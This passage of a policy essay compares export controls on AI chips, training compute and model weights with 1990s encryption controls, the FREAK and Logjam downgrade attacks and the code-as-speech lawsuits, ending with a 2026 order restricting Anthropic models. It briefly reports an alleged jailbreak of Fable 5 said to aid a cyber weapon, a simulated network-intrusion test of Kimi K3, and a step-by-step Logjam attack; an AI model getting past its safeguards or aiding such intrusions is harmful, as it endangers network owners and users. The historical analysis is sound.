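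Nvidia then produced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing score of 4,992 but a connection speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so the A800 needed no licence. Customers lost some efficiency when linking many A800s together, but none when using a single chip.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test for connection speed and applied the processing limit alone. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

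1,979 × 8 = 15,832

That is more than three times the limit of 4,800. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, performs about 296 trillion:

296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20 scored well below 4,800, but it also had to stay under the rule's other thresholds. To stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a large one, officials added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A lower tier of the rule covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20, which has a density of about 2.9, to fall just under the score threshold in the first test and the density threshold in the second.

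The H20 also had more and faster memory than the H100. Training a model depends largely on processing speed, but a chip answering users' questions often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The H20 was therefore much closer to the H100 at that work than its 85 per cent lower score suggests. Experts had made the same complaint about MTOPS in 2000. When Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, it also restricted other chips that matched the H20's memory or connection speed.

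The performance limit has since been raised as well as redefined. The H200, which officials may now license for sale to China, has the same processing score as the H100.

### When a fixed limit tightens

In the 1990s, an unchanged performance limit covered more and more harmless computers and prevented less and less military work. An unchanged limit on AI chips could instead become a greater handicap over time for a developer trying to compete with the leaders. Suppose a Chinese laboratory can buy only H20s while an American one uses H100s. Counting only processing speed, the Chinese laboratory needs about 6.7 H20s to match each H100, or 67,000 to match 10,000. If the best American chip then doubles in speed every two years and the limit does not change, after four years the laboratory needs about 27 H20s to match each new American chip. It must also pay for the electricity to run them and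 find a way to connect them all.

Clustering doesn't remove this handicap, because the leading laboratories use clusters too. In 2000 a buyer who clustered personal computers was competing with a single expensive machine, but an AI developer who clusters weak chips is competing with somebody who has thousands of strong ones. The limit now also applies to the individual chips, whereas personal computer processors were never going to stay scarce.

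This argument applies only to the frontier. A fixed limit may become more useful to a government that fears falling behind, but better methods steadily reduce the computing needed for any given capability. The limit will therefore lose its value, much as MTOPS did, if the government mainly fears that a rival will build a model good enough to plan a serious cyberattack.

The argument also assumes that nobody else sells better chips. Lind and Mastanduno report that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has made AI chips for Huawei with older lithography machines, though with a smaller share of usable chips than TSMC. Once chips like these outperform what the limit allows American firms to sell, the limit mainly affects the American firms. Lewis, in *H200*, expects this outcome and blames the earlier computer controls for encouraging China to invest in its own chip industry.

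### Limits on training runs

Some newer rules count the computing used to train a model instead of the speed of a chip. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on its developer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that this figure is fixed, while the computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months. The Act lets officials update the figure but sets no formula for doing so. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. At the growth rate Ansari gives, the computing used for leading models would also rise tenfold in about 20 months, offsetting the increase.

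A training limit can also miss dangerous models. Ansari names three ways round it:

- Distillation: a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and so gets some of its ability for much less computing.
- Fine-tuning: a developer starts from a model that somebody else has already trained and adds only the last part.
- Distributed training: a developer divides the work among several data centres or companies, so that no single one has to report the whole run.

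A regulator could also count the computing used to build the original model, but then a small firm that adapts a free model might take on the original developer's duties. Regulators in Europe and the United States have relied on companies to report their own figures, which makes the count weaker.

Fixed training limits therefore cover more ordinary models as developers' budgets grow, and miss more of the capable ones as methods improve. Raising the limits exempts some of the ordinary models but misses even more of the capable ones.

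### Signs that a limit has gone stale

The most useful evidence is how much more money, time and skill it takes to get round the limit with permitted parts. Goodman and colleagues observed that this difference shrinks quickly below a certain speed. For AI chips, a researcher could compare the full cost of training the same model on permitted and restricted chips, including electricity and engineers' time. The limit still has an effect if training on permitted chips costs five times as much, but it has very little if training costs 10 per cent more, whatever the ratio between the two chips' performance scores.

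Testing chips on real workloads would also help. If two chips have similar scores but one runs a large model twice as fast, officials are measuring the wrong thing. The H20 already provides some evidence of this for running models, but much less for training them.

Another warning sign is a consumer product that exceeds the limit. New desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many exceeded the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China. Lewis recalls a 1999 commercial in which tanks surrounded a Macintosh that was supposedly too powerful to export. The AI limit affected a consumer product almost at once. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scores about 5,300, and after the 2023 rule the company made a slightly slower version for China. One gaming card doesn't discredit a limit, and officials can exempt it. But when they have to exempt most of what shops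 sell, as they did with personal computers, they need a new limit.

In 2026, however, Chinese buyers still wanted the restricted chips, and some obtained them through smugglers, which suggests that the chips were still hard to replace. If the price of a smuggled chip fell towards the ordinary price while enforcement stayed as strict, that would suggest that Chinese or permitted chips had become good enough substitutes.

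## Whether encryption could be kept from foreign buyers

Limits on fast computers depended on buyers being unable to copy the machines and on few countries being able to make them. Encryption software, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it, can be copied for free, and mathematicians and programmers in many countries could write their own. The United States still restricted exports of encryption for about fifty years, and lifted most of the limits in January 2000. The rules had a large effect on the encryption that ordinary people used, including Americans, whose purchases the rules didn't cover, although people who hold the futility reading treat encryption as their best case.

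### How the export rules worked

After the Second World War the State Department put all encryption on the US Munitions List, together with weapons. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) accept that this made sense at first, because nearly all the customers were armed forces and governments. By the 1980s banks and computer companies wanted encryption too, but it stayed on the list.

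An exporter generally needed a separate licence for each foreign customer. That suited a supplier of military equipment, but a software company sold through dealers and often never learned who its customers were. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had ordered, compared the State Department's procedure with the Commerce Department's. The State Department could take as long as it liked and refuse on very general grounds, and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department, which handled dual-use goods, had 120 days to decide and had to consider whether similar products were available abroad, so companies wanted it to handle their products.

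The government relaxed the rules in stages:

- 1983: One licence could cover several customers.
- 1990: Products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering moved to the Commerce Department.
- 1992: Under a deal with the software industry, mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits got quick approval.
- 1996: The Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. For the next two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key.
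- 1998: The administration allowed freer export of 56-bit products.
- 2000: Key length stopped mattering for most commercial products.

The controls had exemptions throughout. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and American-controlled firms could usually get licences for their offices abroad. But the exemptions did not cover everyone Washington would have wanted to protect. One multinational told the National Research Council that the rules had hampered its use of encryption at an office in China, because a Chinese company owned the site. Chinese nationals then broke in and apparently copied its papers and computer files.

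The government had legal authority for these controls, but the way it set them gave companies little reason to respect them. The State Department published its conditions for 40-bit products in a newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment. The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and concluded it was probably a political compromise.

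### What a 40-bit key protected

A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so

number of possible keys = 2ⁿ

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, uses a 56-bit key, which has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many. If the encryption method has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys until one works, which on average means trying half of them.

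Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Researchers soon showed in public how weak such keys were. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, broke the 40-bit encryption on a dummy order to the online shop of Netscape, which made the leading web browser. He used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, and it took eight days. The following January an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 computer.

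DES lasted slightly longer. In 1997 volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet found a DES key for the first time, in a contest run by the encryption company RSA. Another group later found one in 39 days. US officials still said that reading one DES message would take months on networks costing millions of dollars. To disprove this, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000. In July 1998 the machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the key in RSA's latest contest in 56 hours. Most of the money went on one-time research and design, according to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, so a second machine would have cost much less.

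At that speed the machine could have tried every 40-bit key in seconds:

2⁴⁰ ÷ 88 billion a second ≈ 12.5 seconds

2⁵⁶ ÷ 88 billion a second ≈ 9.5 days

The machine would have needed an average of about 6 seconds to find a 40-bit key and a little under five days to find a 56-bit one. In the contest, it happened to find the key after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys. Trying every 128-bit key would have taken it about 10²⁰ years.

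A stable compromise on key length was almost impossible. Each added bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost none for the user, so customers saw no reason to accept less than 128 bits. If only the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could break keys of a given length one year, a student could break them a few years later.

Even 40-bit encryption could cause the NSA trouble because, as Diffie and Landau explain, its equipment had only a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. If only a few people encrypted their messages, the encryption itself marked those messages as interesting, but if many people did, even weakly, the agency couldn't sort the traffic and its disks filled up. The NSA therefore benefited most when most people didn't encrypt at all.

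### Copies, books and foreign programmers

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, and gave it away. In a court declaration published by the EFF, he said that a Senate bill had called on manufacturers to build in "trap doors" for the government, and that he wanted the public to have strong encryption before it became illegal. PGP used keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and it soon spread abroad.

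Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years. Charles Arthur of the Independent put the maximum sentence for exporting such software without a licence at 51 months. Zimmermann maintained that he hadn't put PGP on the internet himself, and prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The investigation can't have done much to suppress the program. Zimmermann writes on his website, *Philip Zimmermann*, that PGP became the most widely used email encryption software in the world.

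While the investigation was still under way, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The government didn't try to stop the book, although it still claimed the power to control the same text on a disk. In 1997 activists used this gap to export a new version, PGP 5.0. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* describes how they took twelve printed volumes, 6,000 pages in all, to Norway and scanned them. About 80 volunteers then corrected the scanning errors, according to a pseudonymous post by Antonomasia (1997), in *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, and the result was a working program. This workaround was legal but laborious, and earlier versions of PGP had reached Europe without such trouble, which suggests that the activists wanted to show that the rule was absurd as well as to obtain the software.

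Companies had easier workarounds. The National Research Council listed three: an American firm could sell a program without encryption to a foreign firm that would add it, work with independent partners abroad, or sell itself to a foreign company. In 1996 RSA announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software. Officials tried to prevent the first workaround by also controlling programs with a "socket", a place where users could plug in their own encryption. This did little to control open-source software, which anyone can read and change. A foreign programmer could add encryption to an American operating system that had none.

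The controls were not widely accepted, which made them even harder to enforce. Diffie and Landau report that most researchers ignored the rules on publishing encryption code, and that few people who posted open-source programs complied.

### How good the foreign substitutes were

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used methods stronger than DES. The paper also identified 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption. Britain had the most products, followed by Germany and Canada.

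The five researchers found products mostly by searching the web, but also by posting requests to specialist mailing lists and reading trade publications. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the export controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the researchers worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption. A bigger limitation is that they counted products rather than sales, so a program that nobody bought counted as much as a market leader.

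The National Research Council had examined an earlier version of the same survey. The surveyors had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than 10 per cent of them. The brochures alone revealed serious flaws. One British product accepted a key of a single character, and an Israeli one let users set the minimum key length to zero. The council did not think American products were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues also judged foreign and American products comparable.

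Convenience mattered more than quality, because most people used whatever encryption came inside their browser or word processor and seldom installed a separate program. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign-made general-purpose software that included encryption. The availability of strong encryption abroad therefore depended on the buyer. A foreign ministry or a large bank could find it or write its own, but a small office that wanted encryption built into ordinary software had to buy American software, which had only 40-bit encryption.

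Foreign firms had begun to fill that gap by the late 1990s. The Irish-British company Baltimore Technologies sold a product that routed traffic from weak export browsers through its own 128-bit encryption. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, won half the European market for internet banking software after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Hoffman and colleagues quote a US advisory committee's finding that encryption brought in 10 per cent or less of Brokat's revenue. American companies lost sales of entire banking systems because they couldn't supply the encryption.

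### Why the government gave way

A National Research Council committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances and many were former officials, so the committee might have been expected to support the controls. *NRC Cryptography Report* (1996) reproduces its recommendations that the government relax export controls progressively without eliminating them, and make 56-bit products easy to export. Diffie and Landau saw no immediate effect on policy.

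Pressure from Congress had more effect. From 1996 members introduced bills to free encryption exports, the best known being the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act. None came close to the majority needed to override President Clinton's promised veto. But by 1999 a version of SAFE had passed all five House committees that considered it and was headed for a full House vote. A Senate bill would have allowed Americans to export strong encryption whenever foreign products offered the same strength. Under that test, a survey like the one by Hoffman and colleagues could have determined what American companies were allowed to export.

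On 16 September 1999, before the House could vote, the administration announced that it would change the rules itself. The bills went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Vice President Al Gore, who made the announcement, was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley.

The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. A company could export a mass-market product with keys of any length after a single government review, meant to take no more than thirty days. Anyone could post open-source code after notifying the government. But the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) shows that officials could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern". Products for protecting large communications networks, a main target of American intelligence, also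 stayed under tighter control. By acting before Congress did, the administration kept much of its control over who could buy encryption, even though it gave up the limit on strength.

Allied governments then pushed the United States to loosen its controls further. In 1998 Washington had persuaded the Wassenaar countries to keep controls on mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But many Europeans had since learned of Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications, and suspected the United States of spying on their companies. In June 2000 the European Union announced an end to controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners. The United States dropped its licence requirement for the same countries the next month.

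Foreign competition was the best argument against the controls, though it was mostly a forecast. American firms still dominated the software market when the lobbying began, and Brokat's success was unusual. But as commerce moved online, a company that couldn't sell secure software came to risk losing far more than its encryption sales. The industry's lobbying was probably the main reason that risk won votes, which fits Bloomfield and Gordon's explanation of why controls waver.

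Campaigners also contributed. PGP and the EFF's machine made the official position look foolish, and lawsuits by Daniel Bernstein, Philip Karn and Peter Junger raised the possibility that courts would strike down controls on source code. An appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999. Diffie and Landau think the government feared losing in the Supreme Court, and the new rules did allow it to have the case set aside. Because the courts and Congress were both pressing the administration in the same months, we can't use the timing to separate their effects.

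Support for the controls had also weakened inside the government. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software because it was cheaper, but companies had little reason to put strong encryption in products they couldn't sell abroad. Officials had meanwhile begun to defend the controls as a way to catch terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, which led to proposals designed for police with a court order. These proposals were of little use to intelligence agencies that wanted to collect communications in bulk, so those agencies lost interest in defending the policy.

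### What the controls delayed

The controls look better when judged by officials' stated aims. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that encryption would inevitably reduce what they could intercept. They wanted to slow its spread and to use licence applications to learn about new products and influence their design.

The council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, the controls clearly limited their sales of encryption, and few foreign firms had filled the gap. This is good evidence that the controls delayed the spread of encryption, even though anyone could copy the software.

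The export controls also weakened the encryption that Americans used. The law let Americans buy any encryption they liked, but about half of the industry's sales were abroad, and selling and supporting two versions of a program was expensive. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States, but limited the downloadable version to 40 bits because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans chose the download, which was more convenient. Microsoft planned to ship one version of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace if they knew how. Diffie and Landau believe that by the 1990s officials valued the controls at least as much for their effect inside the United States as for their effect abroad. Congress had never voted to limit encryption at home, and the government never seriously asked it to.

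It is hard to say how long the delay was, because the controls affected Americans as well as foreign buyers. Americans were under no legal limit, but the controls had weakened the products they bought, so the fact that few of them used encryption does not show that the controls made little difference. The National Research Council thought that low use probably reflected both the rules and a general lack of interest in security.

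Encryption spread slowly after repeal, which suggests that lack of interest mattered a good deal. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "crypto wars"*, reproduces the summary of a paper that dates the widespread encryption of data in transit to roughly 2010 to 2015, a decade or more after the rules changed. If export controls had been the main obstacle, encryption should have spread sooner. Governments also lost less from repeal than they had feared. The same paper calls the period from 2010 to 2015 a "golden age of surveillance", because police and intelligence agencies could still get readable data from the companies that stored it.

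Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, say the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. That is probably too generous, because for much of that time there were few civilian customers for encryption. The controls were first seriously tested in the 1990s, when millions of people went online, and they lasted less than a decade after that. During those years they mainly affected people who would have used encryption if it had been on by default. They did little to keep encryption from the NSA's most important targets. The National Research Council noted that major powers already used their own systems, some of them unbreakable in practice.

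### The weak keys left behind

The rules kept causing harm long after the government abandoned them. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s the engineers who designed this procedure included "export-grade" options to comply with American law. These limited the keys used to set up a connection to 512 bits. (Such keys must be longer than the kind described above because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts against them.) Many websites still offered the weak options in 2015, although ordinary browsers no longer asked for them.

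That year researchers published two attacks, FREAK in March and Logjam in May, that tricked modern browsers into using the old keys. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe how Logjam works:

1. An attacker who controls part of the network intercepts the browser's first message and changes it to request export-grade encryption.
2. The website replies with 512-bit values and signs them, but its signature doesn't cover the name of the method.
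3. The attacker relabels the reply as ordinary encryption, and the browser accepts it.
4. The attacker works out the secret key and can then read or change everything that passes between the two.

The last step was fast enough only because most websites used the same few prime numbers, which let an attacker do most of the calculation once for each prime. Adrian and colleagues spent a week on each of the two most common primes and could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

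FREAK exploited faults in browsers to attack another type of key. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reported that 36.7 per cent of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted were at first vulnerable. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *Attack of the week* (2015) that the sites at risk included those of the NSA and the White House, and the FBI's page for reporting tips. Logjam affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites and, according to a summary by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), 14.8 per cent of the mail servers that offered encrypted delivery. These figures count exposed machines and don't measure how many people had their data stolen. Website operators and browser makers fixed many of the faults quickly once they knew about them.

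Officials chose key lengths that they expected only the NSA could break. Twenty years later, computers and mathematics had improved so much that university researchers could break the same keys, and the people at risk included Americans using up-to-date software. Anyone assessing the harm done by the export rules in 2000 would have missed this risk.

### Model weights and chips

The failure to contain encryption is weak evidence that controls on AI chips will fail. The National Research Council said in 1996 that governments could control encryption hardware about as well as they controlled conventional munitions, but that software was much harder to control. Foreign users could make unlimited copies of PGP from a single smuggled copy, which they can't do with a chip.

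Controls on encryption and on chips also have different side effects. Software companies often gave everyone the weaker version to avoid supporting two, while Nvidia found it worthwhile to design separate chips for China and continued to sell faster ones elsewhere. A deliberately slow chip also doesn't make other machines less secure, whereas the FREAK and Logjam attacks worked because a weak encryption option on one machine could compromise its connection to another. Putting remote controls inside AI chips, as some have proposed, would come closer to repeating the mistake of weakened encryption, because hackers might learn to use the controls too.

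AI model weights are much more like encryption software, because they are files that a government can't recall once somebody has published or stolen them. A US order of June 2026, which applied to any foreign person, including those living in the United States, led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. As with Netscape's download, a restriction on foreigners also limited what Americans could use.

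Foreign substitutes are already available. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and said anyone would be able to download them. British and American government testers gave it a simulated company network to break into. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. An American control on weights could still have kept a better tool from some attackers that summer, but it could not have stopped them from attacking a poorly defended network. The value of such a control depends on how far the best closed models stay ahead of the downloadable ones, and officials would need to measure that gap repeatedly.

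Producing a rival model is also much harder than writing a rival to PGP. One programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, but training a leading AI model takes enormous computing power. About 90 per cent of that power is in the United States and China, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. That limits the number of possible suppliers, but it doesn't help Washington much against China, whose companies are giving their models away.

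People also need far more equipment to run a large model than to run PGP, which worked on a home computer. If each of Kimi K3's parameters took up one byte, the weights alone would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips. A user could compress the model or rent the chips, and smaller models need much less. But even if a government can't stop people from copying the weights, it can still restrict the chips needed to run thousands of copies at once.

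## Whether free-speech rights limit technology controls

In the 1990s three Americans challenged the encryption export rules in court, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers computer code. Philip Karn and Peter Junger lost at trial, though Junger won on appeal. Daniel Bernstein won at both levels, but the appeals court then withdrew its opinion. None of them obtained a final judgment striking the rules down. Appeals courts have since accepted that code can be speech but have let the government restrict it because of what it does. On that basis, people who publish AI model weights have a serious argument against controls, customers of a hosted model have a weaker one, and chip buyers have almost none.

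The plaintiffs relied on the Constitution partly because Congress had restricted other legal challenges. It had barred courts from reviewing decisions to classify an item as a weapon and had largely exempted controls on dual-use goods from ordinary judicial review. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explained that claiming a constitutional right was about the only way for an exporter to get a hearing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 contains a similar exemption from review.

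### Karn and the disk

In February 1994 Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code for several encryption methods. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. Officials said the book needed no licence. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and they classed it as a defence article, a category that also included tanks and body armour. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued in September 1995.

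Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Richey was willing to assume that the First Amendment protected the code. What mattered was the government's reason for restricting it, which was to keep encryption away from foreign intelligence targets and had nothing to do with the ideas in the code. For restrictions of this kind courts use the O'Brien test, named after a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. A restriction passes if:

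1. the government has the constitutional power to impose it;
2. it furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech; and
3. it limits speech no more than that interest requires.

Karn argued that controlling the disk achieved nothing, because foreigners could already get the code from the internet or the book. Richey treated this as an objection to the President's foreign policy, which a court should not review, though foreign availability later helped persuade Congress. Richey also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn had conceded that using the printed code to encrypt something took more time and effort than using the disk. The government therefore only had to show that its rule made copying less convenient.

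### Bernstein and the licence to publish

Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program that filled less than four printed pages. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd, and wrote Snuffle to show how easily someone could turn a hash function into encryption. He left the hash function out of the version he sent to the State Department, so that version couldn't encrypt anything. Officials still told him he needed a licence for the program, for a paper about it and for a set of instructions in English.

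Bernstein sued in February 1995 and won before Judge Marilyn Patel. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the result by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code is different because it can operate a computer. Fletcher rejected this argument because computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and the same reasoning would then let the government license speech itself.

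Fletcher treated the export licence as a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. Locke had objected to press licensing on the same ground. American courts allow prior restraints only with strict safeguards, and the majority found two faults in this one. First, officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which put almost no limit on their discretion. Second, although officials had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the President, the President had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal.

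The majority stressed how narrow its ruling was. It said that much software "surely is not" expressive, and gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs. It also noted that the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would cause immediate and irreparable harm, which can justify a prior restraint. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, accepted that Bernstein himself might have a good claim, but would have treated exporting encryption code as conduct because most people want the code in order to use it.

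The ruling lasted less than five months:

- 30 September 1999: the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), a short order, withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case.
- January 2000: the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.
- 11 April 2000: the appeals court sent the case back to Patel without deciding it.
- January 2002: Bernstein filed a new complaint, arguing that the relaxed rules were still too burdensome.
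- July 2003: Patel, who had ruled for him three times, gave judgment for the government because he lacked standing, the concrete injury that a person must show in order to sue.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records the last of these events. People still cite the 1999 opinion as establishing that code is speech, but no court has had to follow it since it was withdrawn.

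### Junger and Corley

Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to publish encryption programs along with a textbook on computers and the law. Officials again let the book be exported freely but controlled the programs. In July 1998 Judge James Gwin ruled against him, calling encryption source code "inherently functional" and no different from a machine that encrypts. Karn's case was by then back before a trial judge, and his law firm, Venable (1998), had to tell the court that Gwin had expressly disagreed with Patel.

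In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed Gwin's decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said that judges should also consider what the code can do, and that national security could outweigh the right to publish it. The court sent the case back because the rules had changed, and never decided whether the old ones were lawful. Its opinion still stands, unlike the one in Bernstein.

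*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows that courts can uphold restrictions on a program because of what it does, despite that protection. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program called DeCSS that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Film studios sued under a 1998 law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, accepted that programs can be speech, including object code, but upheld an order that stopped Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. The judges compared the program to a skeleton key and reasoned that Congress had targeted its ability to unlock DVDs, not anything it might teach a reader.

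The two appeals rulings that still stand support a fairly clear rule that the government may restrict code for what it does if it has a substantial reason and doesn't burden much more speech than it needs to. Its case is weaker if it objects to the ideas in the code, or if it makes people get a licence from an official who has no clear standard and no deadline. *Corley* didn't test that kind of licensing, because Congress itself had banned the tools and no official chose who could publish them. The Supreme Court has often struck down open-ended licensing of speech, but it has never decided whether source code is speech.

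### When a control is a punishment

Richey noted in *Karn* that the plaintiff had no evidence of bad faith. A 2026 dispute shows how much such evidence can matter. Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use its AI model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and defended that position publicly. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

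In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that these actions were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after taking two of the three actions. A few days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated it as essential to national security. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

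Lin didn't need to decide whether an AI model is speech, because the speech at issue was the company's criticism of the government. The same argument could therefore defeat a control on any product, including chips, but only if officials imposed the control to punish someone for speaking rather than for their stated reasons.

### Published model weights

Model weights are most like source code when a developer publishes them for anyone to download. Researchers study published weights, modify them and use them to check the developer's claims, which looks much like scientific exchange. But Fletcher protected source code because people read it, and nobody can understand a model by reading its billions of numbers. In that respect weights are more like object code. *Bernstein* did not decide whether object code is protected, and *Corley* gave it only weak protection. The government would also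 argue, as Gwin did about code, that most people download weights to use them.

A court would probably give published weights some protection and then apply the O'Brien test. The result would depend on what the model could do and how officials wrote the rule. A ban on publishing a model that had repeatedly broken into well-defended networks in tests would have a good chance of surviving. A rule that required a licence for every large model, and let officials refuse one for unspecified security reasons, would have the same faults the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption rules. Research papers and training methods are much safer from restriction than weights, because they explain something to a reader.

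Publishers also can't resort to exporting weights in print, as activists did with PGP. At 1,000 to a page, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 2.8 billion pages.

Nobody has tested these arguments, because American rules have so far not restricted published models. The export regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exemption with First Amendment values. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, did put some model weights on the control list. But Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the rule left out openly published models because nobody can contain them after release.

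A company that keeps its model weights secret has a much weaker speech claim. If it sells them privately to a foreign laboratory, it is transferring a product and would struggle to describe the sale as a contribution to public debate.

### The June 2026 order

The government first tried to control access to a running model on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners abroad, those in the United States who were not permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

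According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen turned up only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports a different account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

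The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the company switched off both models for everyone because it couldn't check nationality at login.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company privately and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that officials have often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never sent one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Commerce cited:

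- a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- a regulation that allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second of these fits the order poorly because the regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the order also covered Canadians and Britons.

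On 26 June Commerce let a group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. According to DW, the company had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, among other things.

### Whether access is an export

Under the "deemed export" doctrine, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order depended on treating access to a model as such a release.

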